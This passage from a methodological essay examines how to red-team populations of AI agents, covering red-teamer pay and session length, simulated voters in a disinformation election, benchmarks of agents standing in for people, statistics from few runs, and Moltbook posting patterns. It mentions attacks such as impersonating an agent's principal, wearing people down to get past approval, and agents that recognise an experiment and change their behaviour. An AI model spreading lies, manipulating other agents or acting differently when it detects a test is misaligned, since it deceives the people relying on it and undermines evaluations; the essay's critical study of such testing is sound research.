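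An outsider might not have thought of that scene, but the study had no outsiders to compare them with. The participants also relied heavily on the organisers' ideas. Most kept a card of suggested strategies open while they worked, and 37 of the 82 attacks used one of its suggestions, playing a prejudiced character. The participants judged 52 of the attacks successful, but they were scoring their own work.

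Recruiting people this way can also harm them. Distress rose sharply during the task, and five of the 20 participants had reactions serious enough for the researchers to recommend follow-up support. The researchers had already excluded seven applicants who showed signs of trauma, a reasonable precaution that may also have removed some of the people the stereotype had hurt most.

### What they earn and how long they have

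Kim and colleagues paid $38 for a session of two to two and a half hours, roughly $15 to $19 an hour. In another exercise that Feffer and colleagues reviewed, cybersecurity professionals received $2,000 for ten hours, or $200 an hour. Higher pay presumably attracts more skilled attackers, but nobody seems to have varied pay while keeping the task and recruitment the same.

What red-teamers are paid for may matter as much as how much they are paid. Weidinger and colleagues warn that rewarding easily identified harms can encourage red-teamers to keep returning to them. They paid their own red-teamers by time spent, so that nobody had a reason to rush. On Ruth's street, someone who earns a prize for each private detail would do best to find one careless agent and keep questioning it. Someone paid only if most of the street shuns Ruth's agent at the end of the week would have to work on its reputation.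 The two could be equally skilled and still report very different weaknesses.

Scoring rules can have a similar effect. Feffer and colleagues describe competitions that gave more points for success in fewer turns, and none above a limit. This makes sense if the aim is to find efficient attacks on a chatbot, but it would penalise an attacker who spent days gaining other agents' trust.

Short sessions also favour quick attacks. Kim and colleagues gave their participants 45 minutes, and 14 of the 20 said this wasn't long enough. Many struggled at first and improved markedly after their first success, so they might have found more in a longer session. Crowdworkers in Anthropic's 2022 exercise had about 30 minutes. Shapira and colleagues gave their attackers two weeks, which was enough time for one to find a way to impersonate an agent's principal after others had failed.

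It is hard to tell how common such short sessions are, because Feffer and colleagues list a duration for only nine of the 38 manual exercises, and three of those nine lasted weeks. When a red team tests a population, the time limit also determines which harms can appear. A 45-minute session on Ruth's street might show that one agent will repeat a lie, but it would end before anyone could see whether the neighbours' agents stopped trading with hers.

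## How far can simulated agents stand in for people?

A test in which every agent on the street ends up shunning Ruth's agent doesn't show what her neighbours themselves would do. They might believe their agents' claims that she cheats, or they might remember that she fed their cats last summer. Her enemy could also target people directly, for instance by pestering a neighbour until he approves a payment. To simulate either case, researchers need agents that respond as people would, which isn't necessary when they are only testing how AI agents behave.

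The main argument for simulation is that it would be wrong to run the same experiments on real people. Researchers would have to spread a lie about a real woman among her neighbours, and they couldn't take it back. Spreading disinformation before a real election would be worse. Puelma Touzel, Sarangi and colleagues (2024), in *A Simulation System Towards Solving Societal-Scale Manipulation*, add that this restraint limits people who want to build defences but not manipulators, who can try whatever they like on the public.

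Simulated participants have also had some success. *Improving Behavioral Alignment in LLM Social Simulations via Context Formation and Navigation* (Kong, Jin and Zhang, 2026) cites a project by Cui and colleagues that reproduced about 75% of 156 experiments from psychology and management, and one by Kirshner that reproduced eight of nine from operations management. It also cites the position paper *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (Anthis and colleagues, 2025) for the view that simulation lets researchers test interventions on an unprecedented scale. *The PIMMUR Principles* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites the same position paper when it calls the validity of current simulations deeply uncertain, which is compatible with the method being promising.

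### An election in a simulated town

Puelma Touzel and colleagues started with Concordia, a software library for simulating groups of agents with memories and goals, and connected it to a working server for Mastodon, an open-source social network. They invented a town called Storhampton and a mayoral election in which Bill promised tax breaks for local industry and Bradley promised stricter environmental rules and more social programmes. A language model turned each resident's name, goal and personality traits into a life story, which the agent received as memories. Each agent then got a Mastodon account and a random set of accounts to follow, and introduced itself in a post.

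The town simulation covered 24 hours in 48 half-hour steps. At some steps, an agent opened the app, read its feed and chose whether to post, like something or follow someone. At every step, it answered a survey about which candidate it would vote for and how much it liked each of them. Simulating a day with 20 agents took under two and a half hours and cost about $10.

The researchers compared three versions of the election. In the control, voters only wanted to have a good day and vote. In the second version, every voter cared about having a stable job and not about the environment. The third had the same voters as the control except for Glenn, whom the researchers told to use disinformation to win support for Bill. In a town of 20, Bradley's early lead was nearly gone after five steps with Glenn active. In a town of 100, the election went much as it did without him. Puelma Touzel and colleagues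 suggest that a larger population dilutes one manipulator's influence.

This is weak evidence about Glenn's effect even within the simulation. Bradley's lead also disappeared in the control, though more slowly. The paper describes only one run of each version at each size, so the difference in speed could be chance. The second version provides little evidence about persuasion, because the voters favoured Bill after the researchers gave them a belief that favoured him.

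It is even weaker evidence about real voters. The simulator can draw its agents' values from survey data, but the voters in these runs had randomly generated personalities. Puelma Touzel and colleagues compared the runs with one another, not with any real election. They warn that simulations can't perfectly reflect reality and need real-world evidence alongside them.

### Checking agents against human results

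Researchers can get such evidence by repeating an experiment whose human result is known. *HumanStudy-Bench* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt twelve classic studies of how people estimate, bargain and judge one another. It ran each study with as many simulated participants as the original had human ones, and applied the original statistical tests to their answers.

Their first score measures whether the agents' data and the human data support the same conclusion about whether an effect exists. Let π_h be the probability that the effect is real given the human data, and π_a the same probability given the agents' data. Then

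agreement = π_h π_a + (1 − π_h)(1 − π_a)

The first term is the chance that both show the effect, and the second is the chance that neither does. In one of the studies, people overestimated how many others would make the same choice as they had, and the evidence was so strong that π_h is almost exactly 1. If the agents' data give a π_a of 0.13, agreement is 0.13 too. (The paper puts it at 0.20, which doesn't follow from its formula.)

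Across ten models, agreement averaged 0.397, and the best combination of model and description reached 0.53. Agents tended either to reproduce an effect closely or to miss it almost entirely, which the averages don't show.

The second score compares effect sizes by multiplying the correlation between the agents' effects and the human ones by a measure of how well their overall scales match. The best agents scored 0.265. Even a perfect repeat of the human studies would score only about 0.93, because human samples are noisy. Some agents matched the overall scale almost exactly, but the correlation never rose above 0.31, so the effects that were large in people were mostly not the ones that were large in agents.

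This weakness is a serious problem for research on manipulation. If researchers used such a simulation to find out whether Ruth's neighbours would be most vulnerable to a forged receipt, a tearful story or a week of gossip, it could easily put the three in the wrong order, and the neighbours might then prepare for the wrong one. The agents also did worst in games of strategy, including one about whether to trust a stranger with money. Their average agreement across these games was 0.343, compared with 0.464 in social psychology.

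Liu and colleagues found that larger models did no better than smaller ones. But many of the commercial models they tested, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 Nano, were their developers' small, cheap versions, so the result is weak evidence about the strongest models. The human studies date from 1946 to 2003 and drew on Western participants, mostly students, so a good score wouldn't show that agents resemble people in general.

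*How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers a subject closer to manipulation. Its 30 tests are based on 15 human studies of how people think about security and privacy and what makes them disclose sensitive information. Twelve models had average scores between 50 and 64 out of 100.

These scores are harder to interpret than they look, especially in the 11 tests of behaviour. Each compares how common a behaviour is in two conditions, such as disclosure on a casual website and on a formal one. If *r* is the ratio of the two rates, in the direction found in people, then for any *r* between 1 and 100

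score = 50 + 50 × (ln *r* ÷ ln 100)

When agents disclose equally often on both sites, *r* is 1 and the simulation scores 50. If 70% of agents disclose on the casual site and 50% on the formal one, it scores 54. To score 95, disclosure would have to be about 63 times as common on one site as on the other. The formula doesn't include the size of the human effect, so a simulation can get a high score by exaggerating it. The average of 56 on the behaviour tests could mean that the agents responded too weakly or about as much as people do.

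Individual tests are more informative. In one of the original studies, people disclosed more when they had explicit control over which answers would become public. A manipulator could exploit that false sense of security. In some of the simulations, agents given the same control disclosed less, so testing a dangerous request on them would make it look safe.

### Does a fuller description help?

An agent needs some description of one of Ruth's neighbours to stand in for him. Researchers often list facts such as his age, job and income. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such lists help, using American answers to the World Values Survey. Two open models answered for more than 70,000 respondent-question pairs, once without a description and once with up to eight facts about the respondent.

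Adding a description of the respondent did not significantly change how often either model matched that person's real answer. Llama-2-13B matched 37.0% of the time without the description and 36.6% with it, while Qwen3-4B went from 39.1% to 39.8%. Random guessing would match 27.3% of the time. Even a perfect simulation would fall well short of 100%, because people of the same age and income often disagree, but one would expect the description to help. Both models are small, and Llama-2 dates from 2023, so a stronger model might make better use of the description.

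The descriptions sometimes changed the results more for small groups. Qwen3-4B's agreement with farm owners' answers rose from 33.6% to 39.5%, but the survey included only four farm owners, so the improvement amounts to about seven answers. Anyone simulating a minority on Ruth's street would also struggle to tell a better simulation from luck.

In *HumanStudy-Bench*, adding demographic facts improved agreement for nine of the ten models, though only by 0.033 on average. Adding a life story raised agreement for some models and lowered it for others, with no further gain overall.

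A description can also be too specific to the test. Li and colleagues gave some agents personas written for the topic of each test. When they asked 759 of these agents whether they shred or burn personal documents, 754 gave the highest answer on a five-point scale. With personas that described only a general attitude to security and privacy, 461 did, and 125 mentioned practical obstacles such as not owning a shredder. However, the topic-specific personas did slightly better on the tests of behaviour, so the best description depends on what the researcher wants to measure.

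Kong and colleagues use prompts that describe the situation instead of the person, in two stages. In "context formation", the prompt explains the experiment, including what the participants know and what they are trying to achieve. In "context navigation", it guides the agent's reasoning about the decision, such as what other participants will probably do. The researchers tested the stages separately and together on a purchasing game, a crowdfunding game and a simpler task about how price affects demand. Across four models, agents' choices in the two games lined up with people's only when the prompts included both stages, but the first stage was enough for the simpler task.

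This is encouraging, because the games involve reading other people's intentions, which simulations usually do badly. But guiding the reasoning requires some idea of how people reason in that situation. Researchers can compare the result with human data and adjust the guidance when the game is well studied, but there may be no human data for a new kind of manipulation. They could then end up writing their own theory of gullibility into the prompt and mistaking the simulated behavior for evidence that the theory is right.

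### The PIMMUR principles

Zhou and colleagues looked for problems of this kind in published simulations of human groups. They propose six principles, whose initials spell PIMMUR:

- *Profile*: agents should differ in background, personality and values. If all 24 neighbours are copies of one model with different names, they may agree about Ruth only because they are copies.
- *Interaction*: agents should respond to what other agents do. Telling an agent that ten neighbours distrust Ruth tests its response to a statistic that the researcher made up.
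- *Memory*: agents should carry their experiences forward and let them affect later decisions, instead of just rewording the latest message.
- *Minimal control*: instructions shouldn't push agents towards the expected result. A neighbour whose prompt describes him as gullible will probably fall for the story.
- *Unawareness*: agents shouldn't be able to work out what the experiment is testing.
- *Realism*: researchers should check claims about people against data from people, and not only against a theory or another simulation.

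The team collected 42 studies and could assess 34 of them. Only three met all six principles, including Park and colleagues' 2023 simulation of a town of 25 agents. (The paper gives the share that failed at least one principle as 90.7%, but 31 of 34 is 91.2%.) The Storhampton simulator failed only on minimal control. Glenn's instructions to manipulate people may be the reason, though a study of manipulation can hardly avoid such instructions. A more worrying possible reason is the prompt that told ordinary voters to consider how recent events affected their view of a candidate, which comes close to telling them to be open to influence.

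Whether a study meets the standard of minimal control is partly a matter of judgement. Zhou and colleagues used five language models as auditors, and these flagged 65.3% of the instructions as too controlling, whereas the human coders failed 16 of the 34 studies (47%). The models often flagged personality traits that the coders considered necessary for a varied population.

The team then re-ran five published experiments and changed the parts that broke the principles. The first, *From Skepticism to Acceptance* (2024), simulated the spread of fake news among agents whose prompt told them to show confirmation bias, the tendency to favour claims that fit their existing beliefs. With that instruction, 56.1% of the agents ended up believing the news, compared with 32.8% without it.

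The second was Cisneros-Velarde's 2024 test of social balance, the theory that relationships among three people settle into stable patterns, such as two friends with a common enemy. The original prompts told every agent who liked whom. When agents had to work this out from conversation, the share of balanced groups fell from 60.7% to 34.4%. Some of that fall may come from a change in measurement, because the new version used software to classify written descriptions of relationships as friendly or hostile.

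The other three results differed in direction. In a game of telephone, messages lost their meaning faster when agents were no longer instructed to pass them on "as accurately as possible". In a study of herd behaviour, agents followed the majority less when they heard its views in discussion than when the prompt reported them as numbers. In a simulation of how friendships form, replacing friend counts with conversations made the network look more like Twitter data.

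The reruns are good evidence that instructions produced or shaped much of what the original studies reported. They don't generally show that the corrected simulations are closer to human behaviour. People do have confirmation bias, and without data on how many people would have believed the same news, we can't tell whether 56.1% or 32.8% is the better estimate. Only the friendship result has a direct human comparison, and in that rerun the simulated pattern became clearer instead of vanishing. Several reruns also used old models, including versions of GPT-3.5, and newer models may behave differently.

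### Agents that recognise the experiment

Psychologists often hide an experiment's purpose because people who guess it may change their behaviour. Language models are likely to guess it, since their training data include descriptions of the classic studies. Zhou and colleagues gave five models the instructions from the 34 papers and asked what each experiment was about. The models were right 47.6% of the time.

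In the social balance experiment, agents often cited the theory by name in their reasoning and used it to justify their choices. This suggests they thought of the theory while taking part, which a model that can name an experiment when asked doesn't necessarily do. When Zhou and colleagues changed the set-up so that agents couldn't recognise the theory, the balanced share fell by 26%. Making the agents interact without changing anything else had almost no effect.

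An agent that recognises an experiment can distort its results, especially if the experiment is about manipulation, because deception works only on someone who doesn't know about it. If the agent identifies the story about Ruth as a planted lie, it may refuse to believe it, which makes the street look safer than it is. Or it may play the gullible neighbour the experiment seems to call for, which makes the street look more vulnerable than it is. Both could happen in the same run, so the researcher can't correct the result by adjusting it in one direction.

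Liu and colleagues found less reason to worry that models reproduce human results because they recognize the study. They asked two models to name the source of two studies and compared the answers with how well each model had reproduced the human result. In a study of whether people call a harmful side effect intentional, DeepSeek V3.2 named the source every time and GPT-OSS-120b only 5% of the time, yet both reproduced the result almost perfectly. In the other study, a trust game, they named the source 95% and 65% of the time, respectively, but both reproduced the result poorly.

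So recognising a study is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to simulate it well. But the comparison covers only two models and two studies, and neither study depends on deceiving participants. It doesn't show what would happen in an experiment where recognising the study reveals the deception.

Hiding the experiment also has a drawback. Kong and colleagues report that Gui and Toubia (2025) argue that it can bias the results, and that researchers should explain the design to simulated participants. Suppose a researcher asks an agent whether it would buy a drill from Ruth at half the usual price. If the agent doesn't know that the researcher set the price at random, it may infer that the drill is faulty or stolen. Its answer would then depend on the drill's assumed quality as well as its price.

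This advice conflicts with the unawareness principle, and both have exceptions in research on manipulation. Telling agents that the rumour about Ruth is false would ruin the experiment, but telling them that the researcher chose the price of the drill at random might not. Researchers could disclose the parts of the design that don't give away the deception, then show the full prompts to several other models and ask what the study is about. If most of them answer correctly, the prompts need more work. If none do, that is reassuring, though an agent might still become suspicious halfway through the run.

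### Which claims need agents to behave like people?

Li and colleagues distinguish between simulations that only have to be believable and those that have to be accurate. A believable simulation is enough for thinking up risks. For example, a simulated neighbour might approve a payment without reading the request properly because he was cooking dinner when it arrived. The researchers may not have thought of that, and it is worth investigating even if nobody knows how often it happens. But the claim that a third of Ruth's neighbours would approve such a payment is an estimate about people, and the comparisons with human data give little reason to trust an estimate that comes from agents alone.

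Claims about agents don't require the agents to behave like people either. If 15 of 24 agents on the test forum turn down fair offers from Ruth's agent after reading a lie, that result is true of those agents whether or not the lie would have convinced their owners. Zhou and colleagues likewise apply their principles only to claims about human societies. For example, Check Point's scripted teammates would fail the interaction principle, but that doesn't affect Check Point's finding that they influenced an agent.

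Many findings about agent populations depend partly on a person, even though the agents are what is being tested. Suppose every payment above $50 on the street needs a neighbour's approval. Researchers could have a language model play the neighbour, but they would have to show that it approves requests about as often as he would. They could instead use a simple script that approves a fixed share of requests, and repeat the simulation with that share set at 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%. If the attacker gets no money even at 100%, the result doesn't depend on the neighbour. If the attacker succeeds only at 75% and above, the researchers need to know how often people approve such requests, which they can measure in a small study with play money. They should also test a share that rises during the run, since Microsoft's red team often got past human approval by wearing people down with requests.

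## How much can be inferred from a few runs of a population?

Suppose researchers run a test version of Ruth's street once, and 15 of the 24 agents turn against Ruth's. If one agent wrote a persuasive post and the other 14 repeated it, the 15 opinions came from one event, so the run does not provide 24 independent observations. In a second run, that agent might write something else and persuade nobody.

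For most questions about a population, the unit of evidence is therefore the run rather than the agent. Researchers also decide whether to include an attacker for each run as a whole, so anything peculiar to that run, such as an early quarrel over a lawnmower, gets mixed up with the effect of the attack. Check Point avoided both problems by putting only one live agent in each run, so each of its hundreds of runs was a separate trial.

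### Copies of one model that talk to one another

*Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents* (Zheng, Luo and Luu, 2026) tested whether copies of a model remain comparable after they interact. Each run had eight copies of an open Qwen model, identical except for a private briefing on how to divide a budget. Half got one set of priorities, and half got another. In some runs, the copies then discussed the budget in pairs for 30 rounds, always with a copy that had the same briefing. In the comparison runs, they never talked.

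Every copy took a ten-question personality test before and after. The questions were not about budgets, so changed answers would mean that more than the copy's opinion on the topic had shifted. The researchers added up how far each copy moved on five traits, each scored from 1 to 5. When the budget was a community grant, this total averaged 1.68 in the eight runs with conversation and 0.76 in the five without. When it was a company's spending on AI, the averages were 1.63 and 0.71.

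Zheng and colleagues analysed the results twice, first treating each agent as a separate trial and then treating each run as a single trial. The table gives the *p*-values. A *p*-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the conditions had no effect.

| Comparison | *p*, counting agents | *p*, counting runs |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation against none, same briefings (grant) | Below 0.0000001 | 0.0008 |
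| Briefings against none, no conversation (grant) | 0.014 | 0.125 |
| Conversation and briefings against neither (company) | 0.002 | 0.055 |
| Conversation and briefings against neither, with a simpler memory (grant) | 0.00000006 | 0.10 |

The first result is significant at the usual threshold of 0.05 whether one counts agents or runs. The others appear significant only when one counts agents.

The last comparison couldn't have reached statistical significance, because it had only three runs on each side. Six runs can be split into two groups of three in 20 ways, and a two-sided test counts both the most extreme split and its reverse, so *p* can't fall below 2/20, or 0.10. The same limit would apply to comparing three runs with an attack to three without an attack, however large the attack's effect. With four runs on each side, the limit is 2/70, or about 0.03.

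A few runs can be enough to detect a large difference. In *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together*, 5 of 6 unattacked populations crossed the capture threshold with genuine explanations, and none of 6 did with random words. If the two conditions had the same effect, a split at least this lopsided would occur about 1.5% of the time.

The title of Zheng and colleagues' paper somewhat overstates what the experiment shows, because agents can change without becoming dependent on one another. In further runs, the copies reasoned alone for the 30 rounds, with as many model calls as the copies that talked. Their answers moved by 1.45 and 1.43, so about three-quarters of the extra change appeared without conversation, and the rest could be due to chance.

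The wording of the agents' views on the budget is better evidence of dependence. Copies that talked within a group increasingly used the same words as each other, compared with the other group, while the solitary copies did not. Some of this similarity may just be shared vocabulary.

### How many agents is a population worth?

The usual way to correct for dependence is to calculate an effective sample size, the number of independent agents that would provide as much information. For *n* agents in groups of *m*,

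effective sample size = *n* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

where *r* is the correlation within groups. If *r* is 0, two agents from the same run are no more alike than two from different runs. If *r* is 1, all the agents in a run do the same thing. For 80 agents in groups of ten with *r* = 0.3, the formula gives 80 ÷ 3.7, or about 22. With *r* = 1 it gives 8, the number of runs.

Adding agents to each run helps surprisingly little. Eight runs of 100 agents with the same correlation are worth about 26 independent agents, hardly more than eight runs of ten, and no number of extra agents would raise the total above 27. Doubling the number of runs of ten, however, doubles the total to 43. (This assumes that *r* stays the same as the population grows, which it may not.)

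The right value of *r* depends on what the researchers measure. For changes in the personality test, Zheng and colleagues' four estimates ranged from −0.08 to 0.13. The highest came from copies that had never talked, but each estimate is based on only five or eight runs, so none is clearly different from zero. Treating those agents as independent might have done little harm.

For a rumour, *r* could be much higher. Yu and colleagues' five GPT-5.5 agents accepted about half the false claims on average, but they accepted 43.1% of the claims unanimously. If the agents in each run either all respond alike or all decide independently, these figures imply an *r* of about 0.85, so five agents give little more information than one. Differences between the claims may explain part of this correlation, but researchers who test a single lie face the same problem.

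Nobody knows *r* in advance, and eight runs are too few to measure it well, so it is usually safer to calculate one figure for each run and compare those figures.

Some features of a population vary so little between runs that even one run is informative. In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026) ran the same world of 50 agents ten times. The agents had no task and could post, message each other or ignore each other. Of 37 measures, such as how readily pairs stopped talking, 32 were stable across the ten runs.

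Learning anything about particular agents took many more runs. Certain pairs formed lasting relationships in five or more of the ten worlds, 2.7 times as often as expected from how sociable each agent was. Alisch and colleagues couldn't detect this pattern with only five worlds. So a single run of Ruth's street might show roughly how many close ties form, but not whether Ruth's agent would have a friend to defend it. The outcome of an attack that either dies out or takes over the whole forum would probably also vary more between runs than an average does, but these worlds had no attacker.

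### None out of eight

None of Emergence AI's eight towns of ten agents reportedly withstood all three attacks. What does this imply about the share of such towns that would? If each town has a probability *p* of resisting, the chance that none of *n* independent towns resists is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The largest *p* for which that chance is still at least 5% is the one-sided 95% upper bound:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

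With *n* = 8, the bound is about 31%, so eight failures in a row would not be very surprising even if nearly a third of such towns could resist. Excluding the Grok town, which died out early, raises the bound to 35%. Counting the 80 agents as separate trials would instead give a bound of about 4% and make resistance look rare.

Even the 31% bound is too tight, because the formula assumes that every town has the same chance of resisting. Most of the towns ran on different models, so they aren't replicates. For a model tested in one town, *n* is 1 and the bound is 95%, which is almost uninformative. The 31% bound would make sense if Emergence had drawn its models at random from all the models people might deploy, but there's no sign that it did.

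### Does the model matter more than the character?

*Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives a good reason to doubt that towns run on different models are similar enough to combine. The researchers had pairs of agents play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. They gave every agent the same character, a strategic player out to maximise its payoff, and changed only whether the description was a plain paragraph or a bulleted list.

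GPT-5.2 agents cooperated 76 percentage points less often when the description was a list. The difference was about 77 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 for DeepSeek V3.2. A researcher who tested only DeepSeek would have concluded that the format was harmless. Zheng and colleagues also found large differences between models. In the grant scenario, conversation added 1.65 to the change in personality scores for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash but 0.11 for GPT-4.1-mini.

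Ye and colleagues ran each condition 30 times. If they had used only one format, those runs would have given a precise estimate of cooperation that a different layout of the same words could overturn. Repeating a run measures how much the result varies by chance, not how much it depends on the researchers' choices. Not every choice matters this much, since changing how the game's history appeared to the agents had only small effects.

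A population may also mix models, so a difference between two agents could come from the model or from the character it plays. Roytburg and Ippolito (2026), in *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, separated these two effects in 214 simulated social networks. They took characters from agents on Moltbook and rotated which model played which character. They calculated how much of the variation in comments per post each factor could explain by itself.

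| Models in the network | Explained by the agent's model | Explained by its character | Explained by the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 10.2% | 8.6% | 35.0% |
| Three | 15.6% | 7.0% | 21.9% |
| Four | 31.7% | 5.6% | 4.9% |

The column for runs shows the most variation in the two-model networks, but much of it was probably due to the choice of models rather than chance. Those runs differed in which two models they contained, whereas every four-model run contained the same four. This is another reason not to combine runs on different models.

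The growing importance of the model may have a similar explanation. Posts by gpt-oss-20b attracted unusually many comments, and posts by Magistral-Small unusually few. Both models were in every four-model network in the table, but only one of the ten possible pairs includes both. The rise from 10.2% to 31.7% may therefore be due as much to which models were present as to how many there were.

The effect of character is probably weaker than the table suggests, because an analysis with 43 characters will fit some of the noise. When Roytburg and Ippolito tested predictions on held-out four-model data, predictions based on character were less accurate than guessing the average.

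A model's effect also depended on the platform. In one three-model network, removing a limit on each model's share of posts let GLM-4 flood the site, and gpt-oss-20b went from attracting more comments than expected to attracting fewer.

These results show why researchers should swap models before drawing conclusions about one agent. If the agent that starts the rumour about Ruth plays a gossip and runs on gpt-oss-20b, they should give the gossip's part to another model before attributing the rumour to the character. The results don't show which models are best at spreading a lie, because they measure comments rather than belief.

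### When the attack never works

The formula for zero events also applies when every attack fails. The upper bound on an attack's success rate is 95% after one failed run, 63% after three and about 10% after 30. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026), a study of open-ended conversation between models, used three runs per model in each condition. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) simulated a month on a technology forum 30 times, because a single run gives no measure of uncertainty.

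These bounds are upper limits on an attack's success rate, not estimates of it, so an attack with a bound of 63% might never work. A single failure is enough to prove that an attack doesn't always succeed.

A failed attack also counts as evidence of safety only if it had a fair chance to succeed. If the attacker's messages never reached the forum, the population will look safe whether or not it is. Researchers can check for this by including an attack that they know works. The run may also end before a delayed harm appears, such as the late return to the malicious link in one of Emergence's towns.

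Messages sent to the same agents in one run are not independent trials, because the agents' responses all depend on the same memories and the same early accidents. Five hundred failed messages would give a bound of 0.6% if they were independent. If they all came from one run, they show only that the population resisted them in that run, and the result might differ in another.

Even a correct bound applies only to the attacker tested. In Kurakin and colleagues' experiments, a hundred failed attacks by a weaker model on Gemini 4 Argon would give an upper bound of about 3% on the success rate, but Argon succeeded against a copy of itself in 13% of scenarios.

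### A red team's success rate is not a failure rate

A human red team doesn't choose its attempts at random, so even if it succeeds in 30% of them on Ruth's street, the success rate of attacks may be different once the forum is in use.

Human red-teamers choose which agents to target. If 3 of the 24 agents fall for half the messages they get and the others never do, messages sent at random succeed about 6% of the time. An attacker who has found the three weak agents and messages only them succeeds 50% of the time. The higher rate is accurate for targeted attacks, but it doesn't estimate how often a random message would succeed.

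People also tend to stop when they succeed, which biases the average of their personal success rates upward. Suppose each attempt has a 10% chance of success and every attacker continues until the first success. One attacker in ten succeeds on the first attempt and has a personal success rate of 100%. The average of the attackers' personal rates is about 26%, although each attempt had only a 10% chance. Dividing all the successes by all the attempts largely removes this bias.

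An overall success rate can mislead when attackers learn during a test. An attacker who fails 30 times, discovers a trick and then succeeds ten times in a row has a success rate of 25%, which doesn't describe their performance before or after the discovery. The agents may also change, as they seemed to on Microsoft Research's forum.

To estimate harm in deployment, one also needs to know how often people will attack:

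expected successful campaigns per week = campaigns per week × share of campaigns that succeed

A red team provides no information about the number of campaigns, and its success rate applies only to attackers like its own members. That rate would be too high if real attackers were less skilled, and too low if they had months instead of an afternoon. The formula also leaves out harm that agents cause without any attacker.

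Adding attackers doesn't necessarily add replicates. In Shapira and colleagues' study, twenty attackers shared six agents on two servers, so there were at most two populations. Later attackers met agents that earlier ones had changed.

### Can anyone repeat the run?

Synthetic runs are easy to repeat only if the model stays the same. In one comparison, Zheng and colleagues requested "deepseek-chat" for the runs with conversation and "deepseek-v4-flash" for the runs without. They hadn't recorded the exact versions, so any difference might come from the model instead of the conversation. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which showed one of the largest effects in their study, has a rolling name, meaning the provider can change the model behind it. If the provider does so between the attacked and quiet runs, the change could look like an effect of the attack. Alternating the two kinds of run reduces this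 risk.

Researchers can keep a copy of an open model. Alisch and colleagues used one for their main experiment, but the platform their agents ran on is proprietary, so outsiders can get the model but not the platform.

To restart a world partway through, they would also need the agents' memories. When Alisch and colleagues gave agents the memories of an agent with an authoritarian character, the recipients' answers to a set of personality tests moved about 60% of the way towards the donor's. Swapping the characters instead had slightly less effect. Every swap involved the same authoritarian agent, so the 60% figure may not apply to other agents. But a team that saved only the characters on Ruth's street probably couldn't recreate the street as it stood on day five.

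Zheng and colleagues asked some agents to divide the budget with the model's randomness switched off. Three runs without briefings or conversation gave identical answers, so together they provide no more evidence than one run.

After an update, researchers can reuse the same script, but they have to start counting runs again. If an attack fails eight times on the old model and twice on the new one, the upper bound on its success rate against the new model is 78%. Pooling all ten runs would lower the bound to 26%, but that is valid only if the update didn't change the attack's chances, and two runs are too few to show that.

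## In a mixed population, which behaviour comes from the humans?

If an agent on Ruth's street posts that Ruth's agent is a cheat, the post doesn't show whether the accusing agent's owner dictated the accusation, told the agent weeks ago to warn people about bad traders, or knew nothing about it. This problem drew wide attention on Moltbook, the social network for AI agents that opened in late January 2026. Agents there founded a religion, discussed their own consciousness and wrote manifestos against humanity, and many people took this as a sign of what machines do without human direction.

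People can influence a Moltbook post in several ways. An agent's owner writes the files that set its personality, beliefs and posting rules, which is why *When Agents Talk* (2026) compares such an agent to a "programmable persona". The owner can also tell it to post something immediately. Moltbook's operators write a checklist that every agent fetches and follows at intervals. For a time, people could also bypass the agent. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) cites an investigation by the news site 404 Media, which found that an exposed database let people post as any agent.

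### Reading the rhythm of posts

Li tried to separate human-directed agents from autonomous ones by their timing. An agent on a timer should post at fairly even intervals, while an owner who prompts it at odd moments breaks the rhythm. For each agent, Li calculated the coefficient of variation:

CoV = standard deviation of the gaps between posts ÷ average gap

Li counted agents below 0.5 as autonomous and agents above 1.0 as human-influenced. Over Moltbook's first fourteen days, 55,932 agents posted, but Li could classify only the 9,838 with at least five posts. Of those, 15.3% were autonomous, 54.8% were human-influenced and the rest fell in between. Of all the agents that posted, about 3% were classified as autonomous and 10% as human-influenced, with the rest in between or unclassified.

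There are also reasons to think the method puts autonomous agents in the wrong group. An agent decides at each check whether to post. If it posts at a random fraction *q* of its checks, then

CoV = √(1 − *q*)

An agent that posts at half its checks has a coefficient of variation of 0.71, which is in the ambiguous range even though no human has intervened. It would have to post at more than three-quarters of its checks to count as autonomous.

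A break in service is a bigger problem. Moltbook went offline on 31 January after a security breach and came back on 3 February. Li calls this a 44-hour shutdown, but the times given in the paper are about 68 hours apart. An agent that posted exactly every four hours for three days before the shutdown and seven days after it would have a CoV of about 1.6 with a 68-hour gap, and about 1.1 even with a 44-hour gap. Unless Li removed the gap, which the description of the method doesn't mention, this perfectly regular agent would count as human-influenced.

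The timer also changed. Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), in *Form Without Function*, compared archived copies of Moltbook's instructions and found that the interval between checks fell from four hours to 30 minutes on 5 February. An agent that followed each version in turn would look erratic over the whole period.

Li's results for shorter periods are consistent with these worries. The autonomous share was 9.2% around the start of the shutdown, 47.9% just after the restart and 39.3% in the last few days. Li points out that short windows hide slower irregularities, so the higher figures aren't necessarily more accurate. But an estimate that varies this much is a poor guide to how many agents were acting alone.

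Irregular timing doesn't have to come from a person, either. Zerhoudi and colleagues examined the 100 most active agents and found that 99 had irregular timing, yet one of them had made 58,995 posts and comments with a median gap of 0.012 seconds, which is faster than anyone can type. Li used only posts, so the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026), which studied six agents that browse the web, found that timing reflects how an agent system is built and may change with the task or website.

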